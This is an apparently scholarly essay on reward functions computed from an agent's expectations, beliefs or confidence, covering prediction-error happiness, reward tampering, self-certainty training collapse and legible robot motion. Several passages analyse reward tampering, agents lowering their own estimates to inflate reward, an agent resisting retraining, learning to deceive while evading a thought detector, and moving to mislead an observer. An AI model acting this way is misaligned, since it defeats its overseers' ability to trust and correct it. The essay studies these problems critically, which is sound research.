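Daswani and Leike define a learning agent's happiness as its prediction error, leaving aside whether the agent experiences anything. One of their reasons is that adding a constant to every reward does not change the agent's problem, so it should not make the agent happier. If happiness were the reward itself, adding 100 to the reward at each step would make any agent very happy. The constant cancels out of the prediction error once the agent has adjusted its estimates to include it.

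"A Definition of Happiness for Reinforcement Learning Agents" divides happiness into "payout", how much the current reward exceeds what the agent expected, and "good news", the change in the reward it expects later. In one example, an airline passenger receives a free drink just as she hears that the engines have failed. The payout is positive, but her expected future reward falls by much more, so she is unhappy overall. Each part can come from luck or from pessimism, meaning that the agent expects less than the world really offers.

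Learning corrects an agent's pessimistic expectations, and its good and bad luck average out. Daswani and Leike prove that an agent with correct estimates of its policy's value has an expected happiness of zero. If the environment is also deterministic, there is no luck, and happiness is exactly zero at every step. They relate this to the "hedonic treadmill", people's tendency to return to their usual level of happiness after good or bad changes in their lives.

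Prediction error has some appeal as a description of mood, but using it as a goal has an odd consequence. An agent that earns 10 every day and an agent that loses 10 every day are equally happy by this measure once both know what to expect. If prediction error were all that mattered, the only reason to move the second agent into the first agent's situation would be the temporary surprise.

### Habituation and comparison as aids to learning

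A reward can be useful for learning without being the designer's real goal. Dubey, Griffiths and Dayan (2022), in *The pursuit of happiness*, gave simulated agents the reward

$$f = w_1 r + w_2\,\big(r - Q(s,a)\big) + w_3\,(r - \rho),$$

where $r$ is the objective reward from the task, $Q(s,a)$ is the agent's estimate of the value of action $a$ in state $s$, and $\rho$ is a fixed target, called the aspiration level. The second term models habituation and the third models comparison with a standard. The researchers searched for the weights that brought the most objective reward. Their agents looked for food on a 7 × 7 grid, with these average results:

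| What the agent's reward includes | Food stays in place (2,500 steps) | Food moves (5,000 steps) |
|---|---|---|
| Objective reward only | 1,322 | 840 |
| Habituation only | 1,447 | 1,483 |
| Comparison only | 2,097 | 2,669 |
| Habituation and comparison | 2,067 | 2,846 |

Comparison helps because it makes the agent explore. With a target of 0.95, every visit to an empty square gives −0.95, so untried squares look better. Habituation helps the agent leave when the food moves. In a smaller test world, the estimated value of the food square approached 100 for an ordinary agent but only about 1 for an agent with both extra terms, so the second agent gave up on the old location much sooner.

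The effect of the habituation term can be reproduced without basing rewards on the agent's expectations. Dubey and colleagues compare the immediate reward with an estimate of all future reward, which is not the prediction error defined above. In their learning rule, this has exactly the same effect as rescaling the rewards, raising the learning rate and dividing the discount factor by $1 + w_2$. When the food moved, the best habituation-only agent had $w_2 = 0.9$, which reduces a discount factor of 0.99 to 0.52. An ordinary agent that looked less far ahead might therefore have done as well. Dubey and colleagues kept the discount factor fixed and list this as a limitation.

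If the subjective reward $f$ measures happiness, the happiest agents did badly. An agent with a target of −0.1 gets a subjective reward of 0.1 on every empty square and will probably never find the food. In another task, agents chose among ten options whose rewards kept changing. A constantly rising target increased the objective reward from 32,220 to 34,609, while the agents' subjective reward kept falling. In a larger grid that sent agents back to the start whenever they reached the food, comparison made some agents avoid the food, because it led back to squares they had learned to dislike.

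The workshop paper *Exploration Through Introspection* (Petrowski and Gašić, 2026) added inferred pain to this reward. Its agent treats a negative value of $f$ as a "noxious" observation and any other value as "harmless". The agent uses Bayes' rule to estimate the probability that it is in a hidden state called "pain", and subtracts a multiple of that probability from its reward. In the "normal" model, a noxious first observation raises the probability from about 0.22 to 0.70, and a harmless one lowers it to 0.06.

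In the "chronic" model, noxious observations are equally likely with and without pain, so the agent learns nothing from them and the probability stays near 0.78. This model did better than the normal pain model when the food moved. Among agents with objective reward and habituation, the best scored 2,371 without pain, 3,814 with normal pain and 4,215 with chronic pain. The advantage cannot come from introspection, since the chronic agent's belief carries no information about its experience. Petrowski and Gašić point out that a constant penalty works like an aspiration level, and agents with an aspiration level but no pain scored nearly as high, at 4,171. The chronic agent's "well-being" was negative except at the food, where it rose to about zero.

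These simulations support the claim that an extra term can speed up learning, but they do not show that the subjective reward is a good goal, because the researchers in both studies judged the agents by the food the agents found.

### Gershman's subjective functions

Gershman (2025), in *Subjective functions*, uses prediction error to choose what an agent should pursue. The agent first picks a goal, a state that gives a reward of 1 whenever the agent is in it, and then learns to reach it. It picks the goal using a "subjective function", which depends on the agent's own condition. Gershman acknowledges that a designer could include the agent's internal variables in the state and write all this as one ordinary MDP, but separating the choice of goal from learning to reach it lets the agent plan in a smaller space once it has a goal.

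He wants a subjective function to meet five criteria:

- it should lead the agent to try many different goals;
- it should favour achievable goals and move on once the agent has achieved them;
- it should reuse calculations that the agent already makes;
- it should be hard to game by self-deception;
- it should not depend much on how the designer describes the state.

Maximising value would fail the first, because the agent would keep choosing the nearest achievable goal. Gershman proposes expected prediction error instead, the average discounted sum of future errors:

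$$U_g^\pi(s_0) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t \delta_t\Big].$$

Suppose that the agent's estimates stay frozen while it adds up the errors. Substituting the definition of $\delta_t$ gives

$$\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t \delta_t = \sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t r_t + \sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^{t+1} \hat V_g(s_{t+1}) - \sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t \hat V_g(s_t).$$

The last sum contains every term of the one before it, plus $\hat V_g(s_0)$. All the other estimates cancel, provided that they are bounded, which leaves the return minus the initial estimate. Averaging over possible courses of events gives

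$$U_g^\pi(s_0) = V_g^\pi(s_0) - \hat V_g(s_0).$$

Expected prediction error is therefore true value minus estimated value. For the courier, the discounted errors add up to 1.4 + 0.9 × 4 = 5, which is the true value of 9 minus the estimate of 4. The estimate for the van doesn't affect this sum. If it were 100, the errors would be 86 and −90, and their discounted sum would still be 86 − 0.9 × 90 = 5.

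For a fixed goal, the initial estimate is the same whatever the agent does next, so the policy with the highest value also has the highest expected prediction error. The difference appears when the agent chooses between goals, since each has its own estimate. With a discount factor of 0.9, a goal is worth at most 10:

| Goal | True value | Estimated value | Expected prediction error |
|---|---|---|---|
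| Stay in the present state | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| Reach a place that is easier to reach than it seems | 6 | 2 | 4 |
| Reach a place that is harder to reach than it seems | 3 | 7 | −4 |
| Reach an impossible place | 0 | 0 | 0 |

An agent that maximised value would stay where it is. Gershman's agent chooses the second goal, but as it learns the way, its estimate rises towards 6 and the goal stops attracting it. Gershman compares this with finishing a maze, after which there is little point in walking the same route again. He also cites experiments in which children who had to fetch a pencil took one within easy reach, while children told to play preferred to jump for a higher one.

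It is unclear how the agent would know the true value. If $\hat V$ is its best guess, it cannot expect to be pleasantly surprised, because it would already have raised the guess. It needs some other source of information, such as an estimate of how wrong $\hat V$ tends to be. It could also expect a pleasant surprise without contradiction if $\hat V$ described its present skill and it knew that practice would improve that skill. Gershman says the framework is not yet a practical algorithm, and he reports no simulations.

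### Avoiding and seeking information

Gershman uses the sign of the expected error to explain why agents sometimes avoid information and sometimes seek it. When people overestimate their prospects, the expected error is negative, and they should avoid information that would correct them. He cites people at risk of Huntington disease, who tend to underestimate their risk and avoid genetic testing. When agents underestimate their prospects, they should want to know more. In a 1974 experiment, pigeons could choose a guaranteed reward or a 50% chance of one. They preferred the chance, but only if a coloured light signalled in advance whether the reward would come. Gershman suggests that the delay between light and reward made the pigeons underestimate the reward's value.

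The telescoping result does not support this explanation as it stands. Suppose someone expects a reward of 10 in two steps, but the reward will never come. With a discount factor of 0.9, they estimate its present value at 8.1. If they find out now, the error is −8.1. If they find out at the end, the error is −10, which discounts to −8.1, so they gain nothing by postponing the news.

Gershman also offers a version in which agents discount errors, so they put off bad surprises and hurry towards good ones. This works if they discount errors more steeply than rewards. With a factor of 0.8 for errors, late bad news counts as only −6.4. The sum would then no longer telescope, so the account of information and the equation for goals need different assumptions. The pigeons' choice could instead fit the original equation if each option counted as a separate goal and the pigeons underestimated the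 risky one much more.

A model that can explain both avoidance and demand also needs an independent measure of optimism, or it could fit either result after the fact. *The modulation of savouring by prediction error and its effects on choice* (2016) proposes a rival explanation for the demand, in which a prediction error increases the pleasure of looking forward to a reward, so good news is worth having early because there is more time to enjoy it.

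### Is the measure hard to game?

Gershman argues that an agent would not benefit from deceiving itself. If it made everything rewarding, its estimates would rise to match and its prediction errors would fall to zero. If it inflated the errors by learning more slowly, it would obtain less value.

Daswani and Leike had already described a way to keep the errors positive. If the smallest possible reward is $r_{\min}$, an agent whose estimates are fixed at a value below $r_{\min}/(1-\gamma)$ is pleasantly surprised at every step. For example, a courier might earn 10 for a delivery and 0 for an empty day, with a discount factor of 0.9. If it always estimates its discounted future reward at −50, an empty day gives an error of 0 − 45 + 50 = 5 and a delivery gives 15. Daswani and Leike add that such an agent would not act sensibly, because pessimism discourages exploration.

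An agent that maximises expected prediction error could avoid that drawback by keeping one set of accurate estimates for choosing actions and another, very low set for calculating its reward. Slower learning can also increase its total reward if it already knows what to do. Suppose it repeatedly reaches a one-step goal worth 10, starting from an estimate of 0. If the estimate moves halfway to 10 each time, the errors are 10, 5, 2.5 and so on, and add up to 20. If it moves only a tenth of the way, they add up to 100, although the agent does the same thing. Gershman's reply holds only where the agent needs the estimates to perform well.

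The freezing assumption hides this problem. As in a personal equilibrium, the expectation stays fixed while the agent compares its options, so no option can gain by changing it. If the estimates do change along the way, and $\hat V_t$ is the estimate in use at step $t$, the sum of errors becomes

$$\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t \delta_t = G - \hat V_0(s_0) + \sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^{t+1}\big[\hat V_t(s_{t+1}) - \hat V_{t+1}(s_{t+1})\big].$$

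The new term rewards the agent whenever its estimate for the state it has just reached goes down. If the courier lowers its estimate for the van from 6 to 1 between loading and delivering, the total rises from 5 to 9.5, even though it delivers the same things. Freezing the estimates is reasonable if the agent cannot influence its own learning or if its estimates change slowly, but it cannot show that an agent able to influence its learning would leave the estimates alone.

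Gershman also considers a mixture of value and expected prediction error, with a weight $\alpha$ between 0 and 1:

$$\alpha V_g^\pi + (1-\alpha)\,U_g^\pi = V_g^\pi - (1-\alpha)\hat V_g.$$

The mixture still gives some value to goals that the agent has mastered, and it reduces the gain from low estimates without removing it. With $\alpha = 0.5$, lowering an estimate by 10 adds 5, so the agent would give up as much as 5 in true value to lower it. With $\alpha = 0.9$, it would still give up as much as 1. The incentive disappears only at $\alpha = 1$, where the mixture is ordinary value.

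Putting more weight on value also brings back the problem that expected prediction error was meant to solve. In the table of goals, staying put is worth $10\alpha$ under the mixture, and the underestimated goal is worth $4 + 2\alpha$. If $\alpha$ is above one half, the agent stays put. Even with a smaller $\alpha$, it will settle on the easiest goal once it has mastered the others. If an agent controls both its goals and its estimates, no choice of $\alpha$ avoids both problems. Dubey and colleagues avoided them by choosing the reward functions themselves and scoring the agents on objective reward, which an agent could not raise just by lowering its expectations.

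## Computing reward from the agent's internal beliefs and thoughts

A reward for beating expectations uses the agent's estimates because surprise depends on them. A designer may also want to base a reward on the agent's beliefs because outward signs of success can mislead. For example, a courier rewarded whenever a doorstep camera shows a parcel could tape a photograph of a parcel to the lens instead of delivering one. The camera image would be the same, but the courier would know what it had done. A reward based on the courier's beliefs could therefore tell the two cases apart, if the designer can read those beliefs accurately.

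### Beliefs as a defence against tampering

*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, by Tom Everitt and three colleagues, analyses this problem in a small grid world. An agent earns reward for pushing diamonds into a goal area, but the reward is computed only from the agent's camera image. One tile adds a fake diamond to the image, and the fake stays there as the agent moves. The agent gets the most reward by filling its view with fake diamonds and then walking to the goal area.

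Everitt and colleagues take up Bill Hibbard's proposal to compute reward from the agent's belief state instead of the image. The agent plans with a model that it trains to predict its observations. Since the fake diamonds can come off the lens again, the model predicts better if it keeps track of the real ones. A reward function that reads the real diamonds' positions from the model gives no reward for a fake.

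The agent might then tamper with the model instead of the camera. To prevent this, Everitt and colleagues have the agent evaluate every plan with its current predictive model. The agent gains nothing by switching to a more optimistic model, because the current one still predicts that the diamonds will stay where they are. Gershman's frozen estimates work the same way. Everitt and colleagues argue that such an agent has no incentive to influence its future models, as long as the reward function stays fixed and the model affects the world only through the agent's actions.

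An agent that takes into account how its later self will choose may want to stop its model from changing. Suppose that today's model stores 90% confidence in the first of two states as (0.9, 0.1), and that a retrained model would store the same belief as (0.1, 0.9). After retraining, a fixed reward function would reward the opposite behaviour. The agent could avoid this by resisting the retraining.

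Even without tampering, the defence works only if the reward function interprets the agent's beliefs correctly. Otherwise, the agent can seek out beliefs that the function misinterprets. The beliefs must also represent progress on the intended task, which requires observations that sometimes reveal that progress. For example, a courier who leaves parcels in a lobby and never learns what happens to them has no reason to form beliefs about whether they reach the residents, so a reward for reaching residents could not be computed from the courier's beliefs. If the courier can find out, the designer can give the courier a reason to check by withholding the reward until the courier's beliefs show clearly that the parcel has arrived.

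### Behaviorist rewards and rewards for thoughts

In *Reward Function Design*, Steven Byrnes (2025) calls a reward "behaviorist" if it depends only on externally visible actions and the state of the world. Most rewards in reinforcement learning are behaviorist. Curiosity rewards are an exception, and Byrnes believes human social drives are another.

This distinction is less clear for an ideal belief state. Bayes' rule determines that state from past actions and observations, so a designer could rewrite any reward based on it as a reward based on that history. The distinction matters more for agents whose thoughts change without new evidence. In one of Byrnes's examples, a person feels pleased on realising that a confusing remark from an hour ago was a compliment, whereas an ideal Bayesian would have understood the remark at once.

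Byrnes argues against behaviorist rewards on the grounds that punishing an agent for lying looks the same as punishing it for getting caught. Suppose a lie gains an agent 5 points of reward, people catch one lie in five, and getting caught subtracts 10. Lying then earns 5 − 2 = 3 on average, so the agent learns to lie and to avoid detection. If the reward function could detect the intention to deceive, it would penalize every lie, and each would earn 5 − 10 = −5.

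He cites human compassion as evidence that such rewards can work. He imagines an all-powerful being who offers to vaporise a planet of happy aliens in exchange for a bubble tea for his spouse. He would refuse, even though nobody would find out. He knows the aliens would suffer, and thinking about it is as unpleasant as stubbing a toe. A behaviorist reward function would not penalize accepting the offer, since nothing the agent could observe would get worse.

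This raises the question of why people do not learn that harming someone far away has no bad consequences for themselves. Byrnes gives the example of a big spider, which an innate reward function can detect when it is in view, although it cannot detect the belief that one is nearby. If the spider were unpleasant only when seen, people would learn to feel better by closing their eyes. He proposes that the brain trains a detector on direct evidence, and that the detector then also responds to thoughts. For compassion, the detector learns from faces, voices and other signs that a person is present. When nobody is there, it stops learning but still responds to thoughts about people, so it cannot learn to ignore thoughts about absent friends.

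Byrnes acknowledges that this account is simplified. It is a hypothesis about the brain, and the alien example is a thought experiment. Another of his examples shows a weakness of rewarding thoughts, which is that people can get some of the reward of approval by imagining it, without impressing anyone. He suspects that some people therefore turn their attention to how they look to others about 10,000 times a day.

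### Exploiting an imperfect reading

A reward function based on the agent's thoughts will make mistakes too. If it recognises only one deceptive intention in five, the average reward for lying is again 3, and the agent learns to deceive in ways that the function misses. The AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky similarly argued in 2022 that training against a detector of unwanted thoughts partly removes those thoughts and partly makes them harder to detect.

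Byrnes's *In (highly contingent!) defense of interpretability-in-the-loop ML training* (2026) accepts the objection for language models trained in the straightforward way, where the reward changes the same network that the detector reads. In his account of the brain, though, beliefs and desires are separate. Prediction errors train the beliefs, and rewards train only the desires, which score plans as good or bad. Rewards therefore do not directly push the beliefs into a form the detector cannot read. Everitt and colleagues protect the predictive model for much the same reason.

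This separation makes exploitation less direct but does not rule it out. In a footnote, Byrnes considers an agent with two deceptive plans, only one of which sets off the detector. The rewards would not create the undetected plan, but if the agent happened to try it, they would make the agent more likely to repeat it. He also notes that human social instincts are less reliable in practice than they seem in theory, and he leaves open whether the approach is viable.

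*Features as Rewards* (2026) trained Google's Gemma-3-12B model to correct claims it is unsure about, using a reward computed from the model's own internal features related to factuality. The trained model was 58% less likely to hallucinate than the original, with no loss on standard benchmarks. This shows that such a reward can be useful, but the 58% figure includes the help of a separate system that looks for doubtful claims as the model answers, so training alone may have achieved less. The result also doesn't show whether the features would remain accurate under much longer training.

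### Self-certainty as a reward

Other researchers have tested what happens when the only reward is a model's confidence. A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word, and gives every possible next token a probability. Zhao, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason without External Rewards*, train models to maximise self-certainty, the average distance between these probabilities and a uniform distribution. For an answer $o$ to a question $q$, with a vocabulary $V$, it is

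$$\text{SC}(o \mid q) = -\frac{1}{|o|\,|V|} \sum_{i=1}^{|o|} \sum_{j \in V} \log\big(|V|\; p(j \mid q, o_{<i})\big),$$

where $o_{<i}$ stands for the tokens already written. If the vocabulary had only two tokens, probabilities of 0.5 and 0.5 would score 0, and 0.9 and 0.1 would score 0.51. Probabilities of 0.99 and 0.01 would score 1.61, and 0.999 and 0.001 would score 2.76. The score has no upper limit, so a model can keep raising it by making unlikely tokens even less likely, without changing its answer.

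Zhao and colleagues' method, Intuitor, samples several answers to each problem and makes the ones with above-average self-certainty more likely. They trained a model with 3 billion parameters on 7,500 competition problems from the MATH dataset. Intuitor raised the model's score on 500 test problems from 54.4% to 61.2%, while training on correct answers raised it to 63.6%. On a programming test, Intuitor raised the score from 9.3% to 15.3%, but training on correct mathematical answers lowered it to 8.5%.

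These results are impressive for a method that never sees a correct answer. The method can work because models tend to be less confident when they lack knowledge, so confidence partly indicates correctness. Part of the gain also has little to do with reasoning. *No Free Lunch* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) trained models on self-certainty and two related measures, and found that early improvement came mainly from following instructions better. Models already trained to follow instructions gained little.

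Zhang and colleagues also found that the improvement usually ended within about 20 training steps. Accuracy then declined, eventually to below its starting level, although one model specialised in mathematics kept improving. The models used fewer words such as "but" and "wait", which often mark where a model reconsiders its reasoning. A model's predictions of what comes next are usually uncertain just after it writes "wait", so a reward for certainty discourages such words.

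### Why confidence and accuracy come apart

He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, argue that rewards based only on a model's own outputs sharpen the preferences it already has. Their main proof concerns majority voting, in which the model answers a question many times and earns a reward for the most common answer. A penalty with weight $\beta$ discourages large changes to the model. If the model fully optimised this reward, its probability $p$ of giving the majority answer would become

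$$p' = \frac{p\,e^{1/\beta}}{p\,e^{1/\beta} + 1 - p}.$$

Suppose that $\beta = 1$ and that the model gives a wrong answer 40% of the time, the correct one 35% of the time, and every other answer less often. After three such rounds, it gives the wrong answer 93% of the time and the correct one 4% of the time. If the correct answer had been the most common one at the start, the same process would have made the model more accurate. Real training moves only part of the way in each round, but He and colleagues prove that the model still converges on the initial majority answer if that answer stays in the majority and each update makes it more likely.

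They also trained a model on 25 problems, one at a time, with a related reward for confidence. The model's preferred answer changed between right and wrong on only three problems, and training strengthened the original preference on the other 22. But sharpening on one problem can help with another. Training on six problems where the favoured answer was mostly wrong led the model to solve two others that it had previously got wrong.

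On a larger dataset, majority voting at first matched training on correct answers. Later the reward kept rising while accuracy fell. He and colleagues adjusted the settings of five confidence-based methods, but nearly every version eventually deteriorated, and even the most stable settings failed after about 1,000 steps. The methods failed in three ways:

- **Gradual degradation.** Under self-certainty and majority voting, accuracy declined slowly.
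- **Length collapse.** Rewarding the probability of the whole answer made answers too short, because every extra token lowers the product. If each token has a probability of 0.9, ten tokens together have a probability of 0.35 and twenty have 0.12.
- **Repetition collapse.** Two rewards based on average uncertainty per token led to repetitive text. Repeated words are easy to predict, so they lower the average.

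Training on self-certainty can also fail abruptly. In *Learning to Reason with Selective Internal Feedback*, Lu, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-1.7B with Intuitor. Between steps 30 and 80, the model's average self-certainty rose from 55.03 to 61.54, while its accuracy on MATH fell from 73.43% to zero. Accuracy also fell to zero in a run with a Llama model. The drop was smaller in another of their comparisons, where accuracy with Intuitor fell from 69.7% to 62.7%.

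In one of their examples, a model became more certain while its reasoning got worse. The problem required a list of the divisors of 284. At its best checkpoint, the model solved it with a self-certainty of 93.74. By the end of training, the model calculated that 284 divided by 2 is 142, but left 142 off the list and then checked the incomplete list repeatedly. Its self-certainty had risen to 101.60.

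Lu and colleagues also give a small mathematical model of early gains followed by collapse. A language model can begin its answer in three ways, which lead to hesitant wrong answers, moderately confident correct ones and very confident wrong ones. These have confidence scores of 0, 1 and 2. Training multiplies their probabilities by $1$, $e^\theta$ and $e^{2\theta}$ and rescales them to add up to 1, where $\theta$ grows as training continues:

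| $\theta$ | Hesitant and wrong | Moderately confident and correct | Very confident and wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80% | 19% | 1% |
| 2.19 | 24% | 52% | 24% |
| 5 | 0.3% | 11% | 88% |

At first, training mostly replaces hesitant mistakes with correct answers, but later it replaces correct answers with confident mistakes, which were too rare at the start to matter. An early improvement in accuracy therefore does not show that the reward is a good long-term goal.

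Lu and colleagues reduce the problem by making the reward harder to earn. They sort each answer's tokens by certainty and compare answers at ten levels of the ranking, from the most certain tokens to the least. An answer earns a reward only if it beats at least three quarters of its competitors, each at eight or more levels. Answers too short to compare do not count. In the comparison where Intuitor fell to 62.7%, this method peaked at 73.4% and ended at 72.7%. It delays the decline, but the reward still measures only confidence, and their runs on MATH lasted just 115 steps.

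### Rewarding belief in the correct answer

Auzina, Strüber and colleagues (2026), in *Intrinsic Credit Assignment for Long Horizon Interaction*, also compute a reward from a model's own probabilities, but they use the probability of the correct answer. Their method, ΔBelief-RL, trains models to play Twenty Questions. The model asks yes-or-no questions about a secret word, and another language model answers them. Let $b_t$ be the probability that the model assigns to the secret word after question $t$ and its answer. The reward for that question depends on

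$$\Delta_t = \log b_t - \log b_{t-1}.$$

Without discounting, the sum over a game of $N$ questions telescopes:

$$\sum_{t=1}^{N} \Delta_t = (\log b_1 - \log b_0) + \dots + (\log b_N - \log b_{N-1}) = \log b_N - \log b_0.$$

If the model's belief in the truth goes from 1% to 4%, back to 2% and then to 16%, the changes in base-2 logarithms are 2, −1 and 3. They add up to 4, which matches the sixteenfold rise. Raising the belief and then lowering it to where it started earns no net reward. If the initial belief is fixed, the model maximises the sum by ending with the highest possible log-probability for the truth.

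The logarithm also penalises unjustified confidence. Suppose that the evidence makes it 90% likely that a parcel is on the van. The table compares a reward for certainty (minus the entropy) with the average log-probability of the truth, both in bits:

| Agent's belief that the parcel is on the van | Reward for certainty | Average log-probability of the truth |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | −1.00 | −1.00 |
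| 75% | −0.81 | −0.57 |
| 90% | −0.47 | −0.47 |
| 99% | −0.08 | −0.68 |

The reward for certainty keeps rising as the agent becomes overconfident, but the average log-probability is highest when the agent is 90% confident. The two are equal when the agent's belief matches the evidence, as it does in a planner with a correct model.

In practice, Auzina and colleagues replace negative values of $\Delta_t$ with zero, because large penalties made training unstable. The sum then no longer telescopes, so in the example with three changes, the model earns 5 instead of 4, and it could earn more by letting its belief fall and rise again. This clipping also removes the penalty for overconfidence. If the parcel agent starts at 50%, moving to the justified 90% earns 0.76 on average, while moving to 99% earns 0.89. Without clipping, the same moves would earn 0.53 and 0.32.

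Two other parts of the method limit this problem. The model also earns a reward for naming the secret word, and a penalty discourages unnecessary questions. The belief reward has a weight of only 0.1, and training collapsed when Auzina and colleagues raised the weight to 0.5 or more. The results on 433 unseen words were good:

| Training | Success, 1.7 billion parameters | Success, 4 billion parameters |
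|---|---|---|
| Example games only | 10.0% | 13.3% |
| Example games, then reward for the outcome | 16.5% | 24.4% |
| Example games, then ΔBelief-RL | 24.8% | 33.7% |

DeepSeek-V3.2, a much larger model without this training, succeeded 14.4% of the time. The benefits carried over to other tasks, with the larger ΔBelief-RL model beating the one trained on outcomes by 28.5 percentage points in a murder mystery game and by 11.1 in simulated customer service. ΔBelief-RL also assigns credit to each question separately, while the outcome-based method treats the whole game as one unit, and this difference may explain some of the gain.

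### What rewarding true beliefs requires

A designer can reward confidence using only the model's probabilities, but rewarding confidence in what is true also requires a source of truth that does not depend on the model's confidence. In Twenty Questions, that source is the secret word, which the trainers know. Auzina and colleagues acknowledge that many tasks have no known answer, and that others have several good ones, so rewarding belief in a single answer could discourage the rest. For mathematics and programming, He and colleagues recommend external checks, such as running a program or testing a proof, whose results stay the same however confident the model is.

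An agent's later observations can sometimes be used to check its beliefs. In *Rewarding Beliefs, Not Actions*, Tang, Li and colleagues (2026) train agents to write down their beliefs before each action, using a fixed list of statements that can be true or false. The consistency reward is the share of checkable statements that the next observation supports. If the observation can test three statements and supports two, the reward is 2/3. An agent that states that a key is in a box, then opens the box and finds it empty, has a lower share because of that statement. Statements that the agent cannot test yet do not count against it, and the method gives credit for them later if evidence arrives.

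Trained with this reward, an agent with 1.5 billion parameters completed 93.2% of tasks in ALFWorld, a simulated household, 20.4 percentage points more than an agent trained only on final outcomes. In WebShop, a simulated online shop, it completed 75.1%, 7.7 points more than the best competing method that gives credit step by step. Tang and colleagues also changed how training compares actions, grouping moments at which agents held the same beliefs, so the consistency reward does not account for the whole improvement.

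This method does not need the correct answer in advance, but it can only reward beliefs that are on the list of statements and can be checked against the observations. An agent could earn a perfect consistency score by repeatedly looking into the same empty box, so it also needs a reward for completing the task. The observations must also be trustworthy. In the diamond world, an agent with a picture of a diamond taped to its lens could state that there is a diamond ahead, and its camera images would match the statement at every step.

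## Making a user's beliefs and feelings the goal

The designer of the diamond world wanted diamonds in the goal area, and the agent's beliefs mattered only as evidence of whether they were there. In other tasks, the goal is a person's state of mind. A lesson succeeds if the pupil understands the subject, and a visit to a grieving friend succeeds if the friend feels less alone.

There is a strong case for rewarding the mental state in such tasks. If the designer leaves it out, the reward must depend on something else, such as test answers or time spent reading, which may be poor evidence of what the person thinks or feels. Designers can at least inspect and correct a written model of the mental state. A system also affects people's minds whether or not its reward mentions them. *A Unifying Framework for Observer-Aware Planning and its Complexity* (Miura and Zilberstein, 2021) gives the example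 of a driverless car that approaches a crossing at high speed and then stops. Nobody gets hurt, but a pedestrian may feel unsafe. The car could reassure them by slowing down earlier.

### The observer-aware MDP

Miura and Zilberstein's observer-aware MDP has the states, actions, transitions and discount factor of an ordinary MDP. It also has:

- a set $\Theta$ of types, which are possible goals, intentions or abilities of the agent;
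- a function $B$ that gives the observer's assumed belief $b$ about the agent's type after any history;
- a reward $R(s, a, b)$ that depends on this belief as well as on the state and action.

Unlike in a ρ-POMDP, the belief is the observer's, since the agent knows its own type. $B$ can be any function of the history, but the usual choice is Bayes' rule. If the type doesn't affect how the world responds to actions, the update is

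$$b'(\theta) \propto \hat\pi(a \mid s, \theta)\, b(\theta), \qquad \hat\pi(a \mid s, \theta) \propto \exp\big(\beta\, Q_\theta(s,a)\big),$$

where $Q_\theta(s,a)$ is the value of action $a$ to an agent of type $\theta$, and $\beta$ measures how reliably the observer expects the agent to choose well. Miura and Zilberstein cite experiments in which people's guesses about an agent's goal correlated well with this rule.

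This is a form of state augmentation, since the observer's belief follows a fixed rule given the history. Planning is still difficult. With a Bayesian observer and a limited number of steps, it is PSPACE-complete, like planning in a POMDP. An exact algorithm could not solve some of Miura and Zilberstein's test problems within an hour, though tree search found good approximate policies. *Approximation Algorithms for Observer Aware MDPs* (Miura, Buffet and Zilberstein, 2024) speeds up planning by considering only a regular grid of possible beliefs.

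### A longer route that reveals the goal sooner

Suppose that a delivery robot starts at S with a parcel for door A, where a resident is watching. Dots are open squares and # marks a wall:

```
.  A  .  B
.  #  .  #
.  #  .  #
.  #  .  #
.  .  S  #
```

The shortest route to A goes up the middle corridor and takes 5 moves. Door B is also 5 moves away by the same corridor, so the resident cannot tell where the robot is going until the last move. The robot can also go left and around the outside, which takes 7 moves to A and 9 to B.

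Let each move subtract 1 from the reward, let $\beta = 1$, and let the resident begin with a belief of 0.5 in each door. The resident expects a robot heading for A to start by going left with probability

$$\frac{e^{-7}}{e^{-5} + e^{-7}} = 0.119,$$

and a robot heading for B to do so with probability 0.018. If the robot goes left, the resident's belief in A therefore rises to 0.119 / (0.119 + 0.018) = 0.87. The same calculation gives the later beliefs:

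| Belief in A after move | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Middle corridor | 0.47 | 0.47 | 0.47 | 0.47 | arrives | | |
| Outer corridor | 0.87 | 0.97 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.98 | arrives |

Behaviour is "legible" if it makes the agent's true goal clear. Miura and Zilberstein's legibility reward is minus the distance between the observer's belief and certainty about the true goal, which is $-\sqrt{2}\,(1 - b(A))$ in this example. By the time the robot arrives, these rewards total −2.98 in the middle corridor and −0.35 in the outer one. The outer corridor takes two extra moves, so it is better if the designer gives legibility a weight above about 0.76.

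"Explicable" behaviour instead fits what the observer expects of an agent with a purpose. To model it, the designer adds a type that moves at random and penalises the observer's belief in that type. If the resident starts out thinking each of the three types equally likely, a move to the left raises the probability of the random type to 78%, while a move up the middle lowers it to 21%. The most legible first move is therefore also the least explicable. In one of Miura and Zilberstein's mazes, an agent rewarded for both legibility and explicability took a smaller detour than one rewarded only for legibility. Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa (2013), in *Legibility and Predictability of Robot Motion*, had already found a similar conflict between legible motion and predictable motion, which is what people expect when they know the goal.

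### Whose model of the observer?

In the grid example, the robot calculates a probability that stands in for the resident's mental state. The designer supplies the model of the resident's mind, including the value of $\beta$ and the list of possible goals.

That model has to describe how the resident thinks the robot works, which may differ from how it actually works. If the resident thinks that the outer corridor is a dead end, the move to the left will look like a mistake. Persiani and Hellström (2026), in *Probabilistic Plan Legibility with Off-the-shelf Planners*, call this a second-order theory of mind, because the robot must estimate what the observer thinks about the robot's goal. On standard planning problems, they found that more legible plans were generally less efficient, and that legibility could be improved only slightly on some problems. They also describe an earlier study in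 which people had to act on their guesses about a robot arm's goal, and legible motion made the cooperation more fluent.

The usual update rule assumes that the observer does not know that the agent is acting for an audience. This assumption matters most when the designer targets a false belief, which the framework also allows. An agent heading for X might first move towards Y to mislead the observer, but an observer who suspected this would infer X. Miura and Zilberstein point out that $B$ can include such reasoning. However, if the observer works out the agent's actual policy, then $B$ changes with the policy, and the designer must again look for an equilibrium.

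### Observers who see only part of the scene

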